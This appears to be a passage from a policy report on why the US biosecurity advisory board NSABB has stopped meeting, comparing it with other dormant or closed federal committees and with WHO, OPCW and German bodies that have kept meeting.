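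NIH's case for rotation was sound but limited. Imperiale had served since 2005, according to his biography in the National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use*, and a board whose members stay for nine years hears few new views. Someone must have started choosing the replacements well before the anthrax findings came out, so the timing was probably careless rather than calculated. Twelve members stayed, so "all" was an exaggeration.

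Committees usually rotate their members in stages. The board's charter now calls for overlapping terms, which keep some experienced members in place while others leave. NIH had let 11 members serve past their original terms and then removed them all at once, so the board had neither regular renewal nor continuity. The explanation about rotation also did not answer Upton's other question, since fresh perspectives are of little use on a board that does not meet.

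The board next met three months later, on 22 October, six days after the White House announced its gain-of-function review and funding pause. Officials also asked scientists to stop experiments already under way, according to a public comment in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022). A White House official later said that the laboratory incidents of 2014 had led to the pause and the review, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022).

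However, the White House asked the board about experiments that deliberately enhance pathogens, the issue at the centre of the bird flu dispute. The CDC's two accidents involved unsafe handling of dangerous samples, not experiments of this kind. NIH had dismissed most of the members who knew the subject best, shortly before the government took it up again.

### A policy review and a pandemic

The next gap was the longest, and no accident ended it. It began in May 2017, a year after the board delivered its gain-of-function advice. That September, members still helped plan a two-day public workshop where research institutions compared their experience of the dual-use rules. NIH renewed the charter in April 2018, declaring the board to be in the public interest, but the board did not meet for another 21 months.

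The board returned on 23 January 2020, when officials asked it to evaluate the 2017 rules. COVID-19 was already spreading in China, and the board's work stopped within weeks.

At the next meeting, on 28 February 2022, the chair, Gerald Parker, explained that members had needed to give priority to COVID-19 research and response. This is easy to believe of 2020, since NSABB's members included virologists, hospital specialists and public health officials. It is a weaker explanation for a gap of 25 months. The February 2022 meeting took place online and lasted 67 minutes, so members could probably have found time for it earlier.

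The change of administration better explains the board's return. On his first day in office, in January 2021, President Joe Biden ordered agencies to review their work on biological risks. Daniel Gastfriend of the National Security Council told the board in 2022 that the council was reviewing policies across the government and wanted outside advice, including the board's. The pandemic had made the subject more urgent, but it had also kept the board from meeting for two years. Officials reconvened the board 13 months after Biden's order, once they could use its advice in their own review.

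All 16 voting members attended, some of them new, and they came close to meeting NIH's end-of-year target.

### One hour in November 2024

Congress had meanwhile given the board a firmer legal basis through a law of 29 December 2022, which required HHS to have such a board (U.S. Code, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, 2022). A transitional clause postponed the law's requirements on the board's mission and activities until it had finished the work already under way. The board met once more in January 2023 and finished its report. It then did not meet for another 22 months, so the requirement to have a board had no visible effect on whether it met.

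The board returned on 21 November 2024 for a single virtual meeting. According to the agenda in NSABB (2024), White House and HHS officials had 25 minutes for opening remarks and NIH had 15 to present a new charge on AI and biological data. The members then had 15 minutes for discussion and next steps.

NIH's *Office of the Secretary; Notice of Meeting* (2024) appeared eight days before the meeting. It attributed the short notice to scheduling conflicts, saying that people with the necessary expertise would be unable to take part if the meeting were not held on that date. NIH had dated the notice 7 November, two days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Outgoing officials may have wanted to give the board its charge before they left in January, although the notice does not mention the election.

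### The board's position in December 2026

NIH listed no later meeting, past or planned, as of 1 September 2026. If the board has not met since then, the present gap passed two years on 21 November 2026 and is longer than the one Upton complained about in 2014.

The two-year term of the board's charter ended in April 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has renewed it. No renewal notice has come to light, but that proves little, because the current rules in eCFR require a Federal Register notice only when an agency renews a discretionary committee. The NSABB stopped being discretionary when Congress made it mandatory, and NIH left it off a list of its discretionary committees in February 2026.

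NIH has kept the board on its wider list of advisory committees. The board appeared there in March 2026, in the same set of notices as NIH's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), and again in a notice dated 3 June, eight weeks after the charter's two-year term ended. An agency can easily copy such a list from one notice to the next, so the listing shows only that NIH still counts the board as one of its committees.

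In September 2026, the board's roster had five voting members out of a possible 25. All five had joined by February 2022. Terms last up to four years, so the ones they were serving then had ended by February 2026. Unless HHS has reappointed them, they are serving under a clause that lets members stay until someone replaces them.

The other 11 members from 2022 have gone, and nobody new has joined. NIH dismissed the same number in 2014, but replacements were ready then. The recent departures attracted far less attention, and the normal expiry of terms could explain them all. Those who left include the ethicist Alex John London and the virologist Mark Denison, as well as a specialist in plant pathogens and a former White House biodefence adviser. The board's 11 non-voting federal officials now outnumber its voting members by more than two to one.

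Policy has changed during this gap too. Besides the July 2026 policy, NIH has been rewriting its laboratory biosafety rules, a subject on which the board is supposed to advise under the law. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes how the agency consulted people without the board, through six regional listening sessions, smaller meetings and an online portal. NIH published a draft in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October.

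Such consultations can reach far more people than a board of 25 and may uncover practical problems that a few experts would miss. But participants do not vote or record a minority dissent. They each give their own opinion and do not have to agree on a recommendation, which is why FACA's rules exempt listening sessions.

### What a new meeting would restore

Reconvening the board gives the government a forum where an official can present a question, members can debate it in public, and the board can vote on an answer. This can happen quickly once officials want it. In 2014, the board met within six days of the White House announcement.

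The members' memory of earlier disputes is harder to restore. Minutes and reports preserve the arguments, but not everything that people learned in closed sessions or over hundreds of emails. Some of that knowledge stays with the sponsoring agency. Groesch was on NIH's staff at the board's meeting in November 2005 and was running the board in 2014. Lawrence Tabak and Lyric Jorgenson, both NIH officials, presented the charges of 2022 and 2024. This continuity helps new members learn what happened before, but it also leaves the board dependent on the agency's version of events. That is a weakness if the agency's own conduct is in dispute, as it was after the second bird flu vote.

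Former members can be useful elsewhere. Imperiale went on to co-chair a National Academies committee on AI and biosecurity, so the government still had access to his expertise after the board lost it.

Working relations are harder to judge from the public record. At its first meeting after the gap that ended in 2022, the board spent most of its time on introductions, the charge and questions about its scope, and NIH planned to ask members afterwards which working group they wanted to join. A board does some of this whenever it takes up a new question. The board reconstituted in 2014 took 19 months to report, but it was also waiting for a contractor's study, so the delay cannot fairly be blamed on the new members' inexperience.

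When the board stops meeting, its unfinished work suffers most clearly. Officials widened the January 2020 charge before the board had answered it. They wrote the November 2024 charge to fit the May 2024 policy and relied on that policy's definitions of dangerous research. That policy is no longer in force, so someone would have to revise the charge before the board could take it up.

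## Why do standing advisory bodies lapse?

A standing advisory body depends on its sponsor for meetings, questions, members, staff and a charter, and it stops working when any of these is missing. Several are often missing at once, as has happened at the NSABB. A sponsor can let this happen without announcing anything. Formal closure attracts more attention, but it was rare among US health committees until 2025, when HHS ended more than a quarter of them.

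### No meeting, or no question

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which grades the evidence for screening tests and other preventive care, used to meet every March, July and November. By July 2026 it had not met for 16 months, and the government had blocked it from meeting four times, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group. The consumer group Public Citizen notes in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* that most members were still in place in early 2026, so the task force had not run out of people.

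Sponsors sometimes leave a body idle when its advice would matter most. NIH's leaders have traditionally consulted two groups about major reorganisations, the Advisory Committee to the Director and the congressionally required Scientific Management Review Board. In 2025 NIH cut thousands of research projects and centralised its grant review without convening either group, according to a *Nature* analysis reprinted in Scientific American as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

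A body can also run out of questions if its sponsor decides what it takes up. Under an early version of HHS's *NSABB Charter*, the board's purpose was to provide "advice, guidance, and leadership". The current charter omits leadership and lists technical advice, guidance or recommendations. The board's 32-month gap from 2017 began after it delivered its gain-of-function advice and ended with a new request. Members who notice a new danger during such a gap can write to the sponsor or to a newspaper, but they cannot put it on the board's agenda.

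### Empty seats

The Environmental Protection Agency's committee on children's health last met in August 2025. The agency asked for nominations that month and later promised to fill the vacancies by 1 March 2026. The members' terms ran out in February, and the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the agency had still not filled the seats by July.

The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of a wide range of expert committees, including its advisers on AI, on the day of President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. By the autumn it had formally closed three committees and left about a dozen with no members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*.

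An advisory committee can keep a valid charter after losing all its members. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, dismissed the whole Advisory Committee to the Director in June 2025. A notice published on 10 July renewed the committee's charter until 31 May 2027 (PolicyRisk, *NIH Advisors Renewed*, 2025). Seven months later, NIH had announced no new members.

Vacancies on a committee become urgent when funding depends on its work. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, the Democratic senator Patty Murray pointed out that NIH cannot by law award grants until its advisory councils have met. She said more than half of NIH's institutes would lose all their voting council members by the end of the year. Bhattacharya replied that he had ordered the institutes to nominate new members and promised no delay. Grants can be awarded without the NSABB's advice, so nobody could press him about that board in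 the same way.

### Money and staff time

The NSABB has the equivalent of one staff member working one day a week, which costs $43,539 on top of $147,127 in running costs, or about $191,000 in all. That much staff time may be enough to organise an occasional meeting, but it is hardly enough to follow developments in biology and prepare new questions between meetings.

The National Biodefense Science Board costs about as much as the NSABB, but much more of its budget goes to staff. ASPR's *National Biodefense Science Board Charter*, filed on 14 August 2026, puts the annual cost at $203,078, most of it for staff. The board gets 1.6 staff-years, eight times the NSABB's allowance, while its 13 members receive no fees and share $18,382 in expenses. However, staff cannot appoint members, and HHS was still recruiting members in November.

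Other committees have smaller budgets. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a Science Board with an annual budget of $97,121, and the board of NIH's research hospital has about $67,000, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Science Board Gets Another Routine Extension* (2026) and *NIH Renews Clinical Center Board Charter Again* (2026), respectively. At the higher end, NIH allows about $280,000 for a council that reviews thousands of grant applications and contracts. These figures are estimates, and agencies may not count staff in the same way, but they suggest that the NSABB's budget is ordinary. Thin support limits what the board can do, but it does not explain why the board met three times in some years and not at all in others.

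### Expired charters

A committee can also lapse because an official fails to renew its charter. Public Citizen marks more than two dozen HHS committees as "administratively inactive", the label for a required committee without a charter. One of them, the Federal Hospital Council, dates from 1946.

Sometimes an agency leaves a committee inactive on purpose. The FDA recommended ending its Risk Communication Advisory Committee, but only Congress can do that, so the committee still formally exists but is inactive. From outside, this is hard to tell from an oversight. The same is true of the NSABB, because HHS has not said whether it meant to let the board's charter expire.

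### A sponsor with a stake in the subject

An agency that funds disputed research has less reason than an outsider to ask for a public debate about it. NIH is in this position because it both funds the research and sponsors the advisory body. Shea wrote in 2007 that security policy creates tension between funding agencies and the scientists they fund, and that most people considered varied outside advice essential to reducing that tension.

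It is hard to show that this conflict of interest has caused any particular gap. The NSABB's first long gap began eight months after the bitter dispute over NIH-funded bird flu experiments, which is consistent with the conflict having played a part. However, NIH also sponsored the board when it was busiest, notably during the gain-of-function review, which the White House had started. NIH's stake therefore most likely leads the board to wait for someone outside the agency to raise an awkward question.

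### Work that moves elsewhere

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had lost most of its work long before its charter ended. NIH created it in October 1974, after leading molecular biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The committee helped write NIH's first safety guidelines, issued in 1976, and reviewed proposed experiments individually. As experience eased early fears, NIH exempted many experiments and left university biosafety committees to review most of the others.

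The committee then took up gene therapy, and in the late 1980s and 1990s it debated the first human trials in public. The FDA also had to authorise these trials, and in 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee because the two reviews overlapped. Many people objected, and in 1997 NIH compromised by giving up its own approval of trials and keeping the committee as a forum for discussing novel ones.

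In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. His death renewed interest in outside review but did not restore the former role of NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. In 2016, on the advice of an expert panel, NIH limited the committee's reviews to exceptional cases. In 2019 it ended the reviews, renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, and gave it a broad remit to discuss emerging biotechnology.

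HHS terminated the renamed committee in June 2025. Public Citizen reported that the official reason was cost. At the last meeting, Bhattacharya told members that the decision did not mean he was less committed to seeking advice. A former member said the government was closing its eyes to the technological future.

NIH had good reason to give up the trial reviews, because the FDA was doing the same job with legal powers and gene therapy had become fairly familiar. But neither the FDA nor any other public committee took over the wider task of discussing unfamiliar technologies before they cause trouble. When NIH published its draft of new laboratory biosafety rules in August 2026, the committee that had helped write the original guidelines no longer existed, and the NSABB was not meeting.

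The independent review body in the July 2026 policy could draw work away from the NSABB in a similar way. Officials may have less reason to consult the board once another group of experts handles the hardest cases, even though that group takes over none of the board's formal duties.

Agencies can also consult groups that FACA does not cover, or that they claim it does not. The FDA had begun consulting its drug committees less often well before 2025. Between May 2025 and February 2026, it held six "expert panels" outside the FACA system. Public Citizen reports that the public could not testify at the panel on menopause and that no conflict-of-interest statements were on record for its members. The FDA later removed most of the warnings that the panel had discussed. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five critics of mainstream climate science to write a report in private. In January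 2026, a court ruled in favour of two advocacy groups that had sued over the report under FACA.

### Officials who leave

A standing advisory body needs someone in government who wants its advice and knows enough to frame the question, as National Security Council staff did in 2022.

As many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security by the end of Joe Biden's presidency. The number fell rapidly after Trump returned to office, and at times nobody there worked solely on the subject. These figures come from former officials, most of whom served under both presidents, in an August 2026 *Washington Post* article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. The White House removed all the staff of its pandemic office, which it revived when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. It also shut the National Security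 Council's health security unit. A few temporary staff filled in, including a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from the research organisation RAND.

A White House official did not address questions about staffing but said that the administration had been developing policy for more than a year and was strengthening Biden's rules, which the official called inadequate. The administration produced its policy on high-risk research in July 2026. The president had also ordered a revised policy, due by August 2025, on screening buyers of synthetic DNA, but it had not appeared a year later. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (September 2026) urged Trump to restore the lost capacity before the next crisis.

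The NSABB has lost contacts at NIH too. Jeffery Taubenberger, the acting head of NIH's infectious disease institute, left that post in May 2026, according to HealthDay's *Acting NIAID Chief Steps Down Amid Ebola, Hantavirus Concerns* (2026). In September, NIH still listed him in that post on the board's roster of non-voting federal members. The board's chair, Rachel Levinson, was appointed when the officials who chose her were about to leave. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025) announced her appointment on 7 January 2025, 13 days before the change of president.

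### A law without money

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 without repealing the law that created it. That law, the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, set up the office to advise congressional committees on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. Unlike the NSABB, the office had a large professional staff, who recruited a panel of outside experts for each study. It produced about 750 reports and papers, including work in 1993 on the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

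Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year. Its critics argued that its studies took too long and that other organisations could do the work, and some conservatives still resented its sceptical 1980s reports on missile defence. Congress stopped funding it, and it closed on 29 September 1995.

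The office's balanced governing board did not save it, perhaps because a balanced board gives neither party a strong reason to fight for the office. The 1972 act has made a revival legally simple for three decades, but lawmakers' several attempts have failed. In 2019 a House committee proposed $6 million to reopen the office, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. GAO has meanwhile built up its own technology assessments, which weakens the case for reopening the office.

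### A required board with no members

Congress created the National Science Board in 1950, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. The board advises the president and Congress and must approve the foundation's budget. Its members serve six-year terms, staggered to prevent complete turnover. On 24 April 2026, all 22 members received an email dismissing them immediately, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The board was due to meet on 5 May, and members said it was also due to release a report on how the United States was losing scientific ground to China.

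The board had already lost some of its influence. Its chair, Victor McCrary, said the White House budget office had told the foundation's leaders not to share spending plans with the board, whose legal duties included approving the budget. Some scientists thought the members should have protested more forcefully. One dismissed member, Marvi Matos Rodriguez, agreed that they "should have been speaking up all along".

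The White House later gave a constitutional reason for the dismissals, citing *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about patent judges whose decisions no Senate-confirmed official could review. The science board's members are not confirmed by the Senate either, and they have power over a budget, so the concern is reasonable. But it does not explain why the dismissals had to come before the update to the law that the White House said it wanted. The argument would also be much weaker against a board that only gives advice, such as the NSABB.

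Only Congress can abolish the science board, but by July UCS had seen no sign that the government was re-establishing it. The foundation has had no permanent director since April 2025, and the official filling the role temporarily plans to leave at the end of 2026, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote*.

### The vaccine committee

In June 2025 the HHS secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the CDC. He accused the committee of conflicts of interest and of acting as a "rubber stamp" for drug companies. The new members he appointed met three times that year and weakened the recommendations on hepatitis B and COVID-19 vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

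On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, ruled that Kennedy had broken FACA's balance requirement and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside the committee's votes. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that HHS appealed only the block on the appointees. In October, after two meetings had been cancelled, HHS's lawyer told the appeal judges that the committee could not meet because the court might block any new members as well. The chief judge, David Barron, doubted whether Murphy had explained the legal basis for barring the appointees.

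HHS issued a new charter for the vaccine panel on 6 April but withdrew it in May because the department had not allowed enough time for public comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Rescinds Vaccine Panel Charter After Administrative Error* (2026). In early December Kennedy had still not seated replacements, although the CDC had opened nominations, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

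Kennedy's defenders say that he did what other administrations had done. Malone and Malone report in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that Biden's EPA administrator replaced two scientific committees in 2021, and that a court rejected a challenge from advisers who had lost their seats. Robert Malone is not a neutral source, since Kennedy had appointed him to the vaccine committee, but the precedent suggests that a new administration is usually allowed to dismiss a board's members. Murphy objected to the replacements Kennedy chose.

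The ruling shows that a court can use the balance rule to stop an unqualified committee from voting, but a court order does not supply qualified members. Patients are affected in the meantime. The FDA approved a new Moderna flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, but private insurers do not have to cover it free of charge until the committee recommends it.

### How many committees closed in 2025?

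Most of the closures followed an executive order of February 2025 that told agencies to disband unnecessary committees. Four organisations have counted the results.

| Who counted | Which committees | Period | Number ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, in Scientific American | HHS | 2025 | 77 |
| Public Citizen | HHS | 2025 | 75 of 273 |
| Bloomberg Law | The whole federal government | October 2024 to September 2025 | About 160 |
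| Union of Concerned Scientists | Science agencies | 2025 | 150 |

*Nature* used the government's records of FACA committees, which go back to 1997. HHS had ended only two committees in fiscal year 2024 and had ended more than ten in only one earlier year on record. Public Citizen combined the government database with Federal Register notices and news reports. Bloomberg Law used preliminary data downloaded on 29 October 2025, and its total includes six committees that closed under Biden. The figure of 150 comes from an NPR report, Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*. UCS says it did its own count because the official database had not recorded terminations after 2024.

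The small gap between the two HHS totals probably comes from how Public Citizen sorted its list. Its main table leaves out the FDA and marks 75 committees as terminated, but two of those belonged to the US Agency for International Development. Removing those two and adding four closed FDA committees gives 77, *Nature*'s figure. The match could be a coincidence, because the table seems to list one committee on human research subjects twice and leaves out a committee on newborn screening that Public Citizen elsewhere reports as closed.

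Of the 75 closed HHS committees that Public Citizen counted, 49 were at NIH, and most of those scored grant applications. NIH has moved much of that work to temporary panels run by its Center for Scientific Review, so the government still gets outside opinions on grants. But the new panels are exempt from FACA's rules on balance and openness, and Christoph Buettner, a Rutgers University professor who has chaired panels of both kinds, told Bloomberg Law that the quality of review had suffered. Judging by their names, about 40 of the 75 committees reviewed applications. The other 35 or so gave other kinds of advice, and their closures alone far exceed the total in any normal year.

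Government advisory committees regularly open and close. Bloomberg Law found that an average of 47 opened and 39 closed each year from 1997. In 2025, the administration had created only six by autumn.

Counts of closures also miss committees that stopped meeting but were never closed. HHS held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous ten years. For a board like the NSABB, which nobody has closed, that drop is more informative than the number of closures.

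### Were the closed committees redundant?

A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told *Nature* that a "glut of redundant, taxpayer-funded advisory committees" had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. NASA, which ended six of its 11 committees, told NPR that it had merged several into one. The Department of Energy replaced six specialist committees with one covering all of its science. The new committee's chair, Persis Drell, said she understood researchers' concerns and wanted to reassure them that the committee was listening. Juan Meza, a mathematician who had served on one of the six committees it replaced, doubted that people with only a passing knowledge of a field could give good advice on it.

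Carrie Wolinetz, who used to head the NIH science policy office that runs the NSABB, opposed the scale of the cuts. But she thought it sensible to check regularly whether each committee still justified its cost, because some become obsolete "vestiges".

The government has not shown that it made such a check. It gave NPR no reasons for closing particular committees, and almost a third of the closures Bloomberg Law counted went against the responsible agency's recommendation. The Department of Transportation, for instance, wanted to keep a committee on the dangers of lithium batteries in aircraft. The closures also save little money. A fruit and vegetable committee at the Department of Agriculture spent $81,000 in its last full year, mostly on flights, and one member said it could have met online.

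### When is dormancy harmless?

A dormant body does little harm if there is nothing left for it to advise on. One of the inactive HHS committees was meant to advise on a federal insurance scheme for long-term care, which Congress repealed in 2013 before it had enrolled anyone. Dormancy also matters less when another competent body has taken over the work, as the FDA did with gene therapy trials.

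Losing an advisory body is more harmful when the problem continues and nobody else is dealing with it. The CDC's committee on infection control in hospitals issued 540 recommendations over more than three decades, and the agency adopted about 90 percent of them. HHS closed the committee in March 2025 while it was working on *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus that spreads in hospitals. Hilary Babcock, a former member, told NPR that the CDC's interim guidance was still available but was not being updated. The harm from such a closure builds up slowly, and it is hard to prove that the committee would have prevented any particular infection.

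Some quiet periods are reasonable for a board on dual-use research. HHS adopted its review process for enhanced pathogens in December 2017, for example, and the NSABB could not have judged the results a month later. The present gap is harder to defend because the board's questions about AI and biological data remain unanswered. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its models were close to being able to significantly increase existing biological risks, and the models have improved since.

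## What keeps an advisory body working between crises?

Advisory bodies tend to keep working between crises when their members have a reason to meet that doesn't depend on an official suddenly needing advice, such as a supply of research proposals, a treaty conference on a fixed date, or local committees that want help. The best examples also serve many governments, or scientific organisations outside government, so no single administration can close them, and this protection may matter more than anything in their charters.

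### A supply of research proposals

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but two laboratories still hold stocks of variola, the virus that causes it. One belongs to the CDC in Atlanta and the other to Vector, a Russian state research centre in Siberia. In 1999 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, postponed a plan to destroy the stocks so that scientists could finish work on tests, drugs and vaccines. WHO set up the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research to oversee that work.

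*Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) describes how the committee reviews research. A laboratory that wants to use live virus sends a proposal to WHO. The full committee, or a subcommittee that includes poxvirus experts, debates the proposal and either refuses permission or grants it for a defined purpose and period. The laboratory presents its results at the committee's annual meeting and can ask for more time if the project is unfinished. Each approval therefore gives the committee work for a later meeting. *Are We Prepared in Case of a Possible Smallpox-Like Disease Emergence?* explains that laboratories cannot start a study with live virus until WHO approves it, so they have their own reason to want the committee to meet.

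WHO's smallpox committee held its 26th meeting in November 2024, an average of one a year since 1999. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* lists meetings in November 2020 and, online, in November 2021. The NSABB did not meet between January 2020 and February 2022, which its chair attributed to COVID-19. The smallpox committee also includes virologists and public health specialists, who were probably just as busy as the NSABB's members.

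WHO's member states also expect to hear about the committee's work. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), a resolution of the Assembly, told the Director-General to continue the committee and to report every year on the research. The Assembly has set dates for larger reviews too. In 2007 it asked for one by its 2011 meeting, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). In 2024 it agreed with the committee's consensus advice that the laboratories should keep the virus, and it plans to revisit the question by 2029.

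An earlier change in the committee's design suggests the caseload and calendar matter. Moss and Smith recount that a WHO committee on smallpox and related viruses met every year from 1982 to 1988. An ad hoc committee followed, to consider whether to keep or destroy the remaining virus, and it met only in 1990, 1994 and 1999. Annual meetings resumed when WHO created the present committee to supervise continuing research. The sponsor and the subject stayed the same throughout. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the ad hoc committee also approved some research, and governments may have wanted closer supervision after 1999, having just put off destroying the virus.

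A steady caseload can also keep a committee going for longer than it should. The People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, delivered to WHO's Executive Board on behalf of three campaign groups, pointed out that a major review in 2011 had found the research programme close to its end. The number of approved projects should then have been falling towards zero, but the committee's report showed the opposite. The laboratories that propose the research are also close to the people who judge it. WHO lists a representative of each laboratory alongside the committee's chair and 16 members. The campaigners' criticism is fair but incomplete, because regulators have since approved two smallpox drugs and safer vaccines, so the later work may have been worth doing.

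The unbroken run of meetings may have ended. As of June 2026, WHO's page had no report of a meeting in 2025.

### A treaty with five-yearly conferences

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The treaty provides for a Scientific Advisory Board, so a new Director-General cannot simply abolish it. The board first met in 1998, according to *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), a short history reposted on a blog.

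By spring 2025 the OPCW board had held 39 sessions, or roughly 1.4 a year. The NSABB has the same average, but its meetings cluster around the charges it is given. After its 26th session in October 2017, the OPCW board held 13 more by spring 2025. NIH lists five NSABB meetings for the same period. The OPCW board has recently slowed to about one session a year, meeting in May 2024 and April 2025, with the next session planned for May 2026.

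The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the board reports to each one on developments in science and technology. This gives the board a large task with a deadline that no official has to set. The board also plans ahead. Its October 2017 agenda, published by the OPCW, included time for a roadmap of its future work and for identifying key issues in science and technology.

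This freedom allowed the board to take up AI without waiting for an accident. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces this work to 2012, when the board told the third review conference that databases of biologically active chemicals were growing. The board discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017, gave it part of a section in its 2018 conference report, held another workshop in 2022 and recommended close monitoring in 2023. In 2024 it recommended a dedicated group, and the Director-General set one up (OPCW, 2025). The board did not move quickly, although for much of that time AI probably offered little help to would-be poisoners.

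The board uses temporary working groups to bring in expertise its members lack. The AI group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. Its mandate ran for calendar year 2025. It met in full three times, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, and held online meetings every two weeks from March to November. It heard 26 presentations, including three from the OPCW's inspection and verification staff.

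In its March 2026 report, the group warned that AI tools for planning chemical synthesis could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify a toxic chemical. It also warned that automated laboratories that customers operate remotely could remove some of the signs that inspectors look for. The group advised the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs for governments, such as unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms, and to track companies that offer such tools to the public without checking who the users are. But misuse was only part of the group's work, and half of its 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI in verification, staffing and training.

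The group concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient" and asked the OPCW to keep watching the field through its staff, expert meetings or smaller groups of the board. The board continues after the group has dissolved, so it can act on this request. The OPCW scheduled the board's fortieth session for 5 to 8 May 2026, according to its *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

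It also helps that the board has a secretary on the OPCW's staff and takes in new members a few at a time, with five joining in 2024 (OPCW, 2024) and four in 2025. The Director-General also answers its advice in writing. OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) went to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, about two months after the board reported. FACA does not require US agencies to respond in writing to the boards that advise them.

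The board's funding is less secure than its treaty basis. The European Union and the United States paid for the AI group's activities, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. A board that relies on donors for its working groups could lose those groups if the donors' priorities change.

### Local committees that need help

Germany's Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research has no government sponsor. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds much of the country's academic research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, created it to promote their joint recommendations on dual-use research. It first met on 13 February 2015, according to the DFG.

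Under the recommendations, research institutions should set up their own ethics committees for research with security risks. The Joint Committee encourages this, supplies sample texts and guides the local committees' work. It also brings them together at a regular forum, whose fourth meeting was in Munich in 2024, according to DFG. The local committees give the national one work in years when no experiment makes the news. They may also give it early knowledge of problems, which the NSABB lacks.

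The committee can look for new problems without waiting for a formal charge. Leopoldina's *The Handling of Security-Relevant Research in Germany* describes the committee's job as following developments, identifying where action is needed and advising its two sponsors. The committee has its own office at the Leopoldina in Berlin and has published five progress reports in less than ten years. The head of the office, Johannes Fritsch, co-wrote the latest, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert's *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (2024), which deals with the growing influence of national security interests on science. The sponsors have since extended the committee's mandate to 2030, according to Leopoldina.

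This record shows that the committee is stable, but it is weaker evidence of whether the committee restrains risky work. The arrangement relies on scientists to govern themselves, which critics of the NSABB's first framework thought would be too permissive. DFG also has the same conflict of interest as NIH. The sponsors may keep renewing the mandate partly because helping universities run ethics committees is less contentious than telling a laboratory to withhold its methods.

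### Two boards in one US department

The National Biodefense Science Board can be compared with the NSABB because both are within HHS. Congress required the biodefense board in a 2006 law, and ASPR, the department's preparedness agency, sponsors it. The board advises on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

Its charter of August 2026, published by ASPR, is stricter than the NSABB's in several ways. The board must meet in public at least twice a year, and at least once in person, whereas the NSABB meets as needed. It must also send any recommendation or report it gives HHS to the responsible committees of Congress. The charter assigns 12 of the 13 voting seats by category: four for the drug, biotechnology and device industries, four for universities, and one each for a practising health professional, a consumer organisation, an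 expert in child health and a public health official from a state, tribal, territorial or local government. The secretary decides what kind of expert should fill the thirteenth. Members may serve no more than two consecutive three-year terms.

Fixed membership categories make some vacancies easier to notice. If the child health seat is empty, paediatricians know they are unrepresented, but when a board of "up to 25" shrinks to five, no particular group is missing a seat. The categories can also slow recruitment, because the secretary cannot fill an industry seat with a professor.

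Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the HHS secretary, signed this charter four months after the NSABB's last known charter ran out. The sponsoring agency is a more likely explanation for the difference than a legal requirement or a general decision to let biosecurity boards lapse, since Congress requires both boards and Kennedy is responsible for both. ASPR exists to prepare for emergencies and gives its board far more staff time than the NSABB gets from NIH, which mainly funds research.

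The biodefense board provides the weakest evidence of the four. Its most visible recent activity is administrative, a call for members that ASPR ran from 22 October to 22 November 2026, which asked applicants for a three-year unpaid commitment and financial disclosures. The charter requires two meetings a year but sets no penalty for missing them and does not let members call a meeting. The requirement makes inactivity easier to criticise, but only if someone in Congress or the press notices it.

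### A science body still under negotiation

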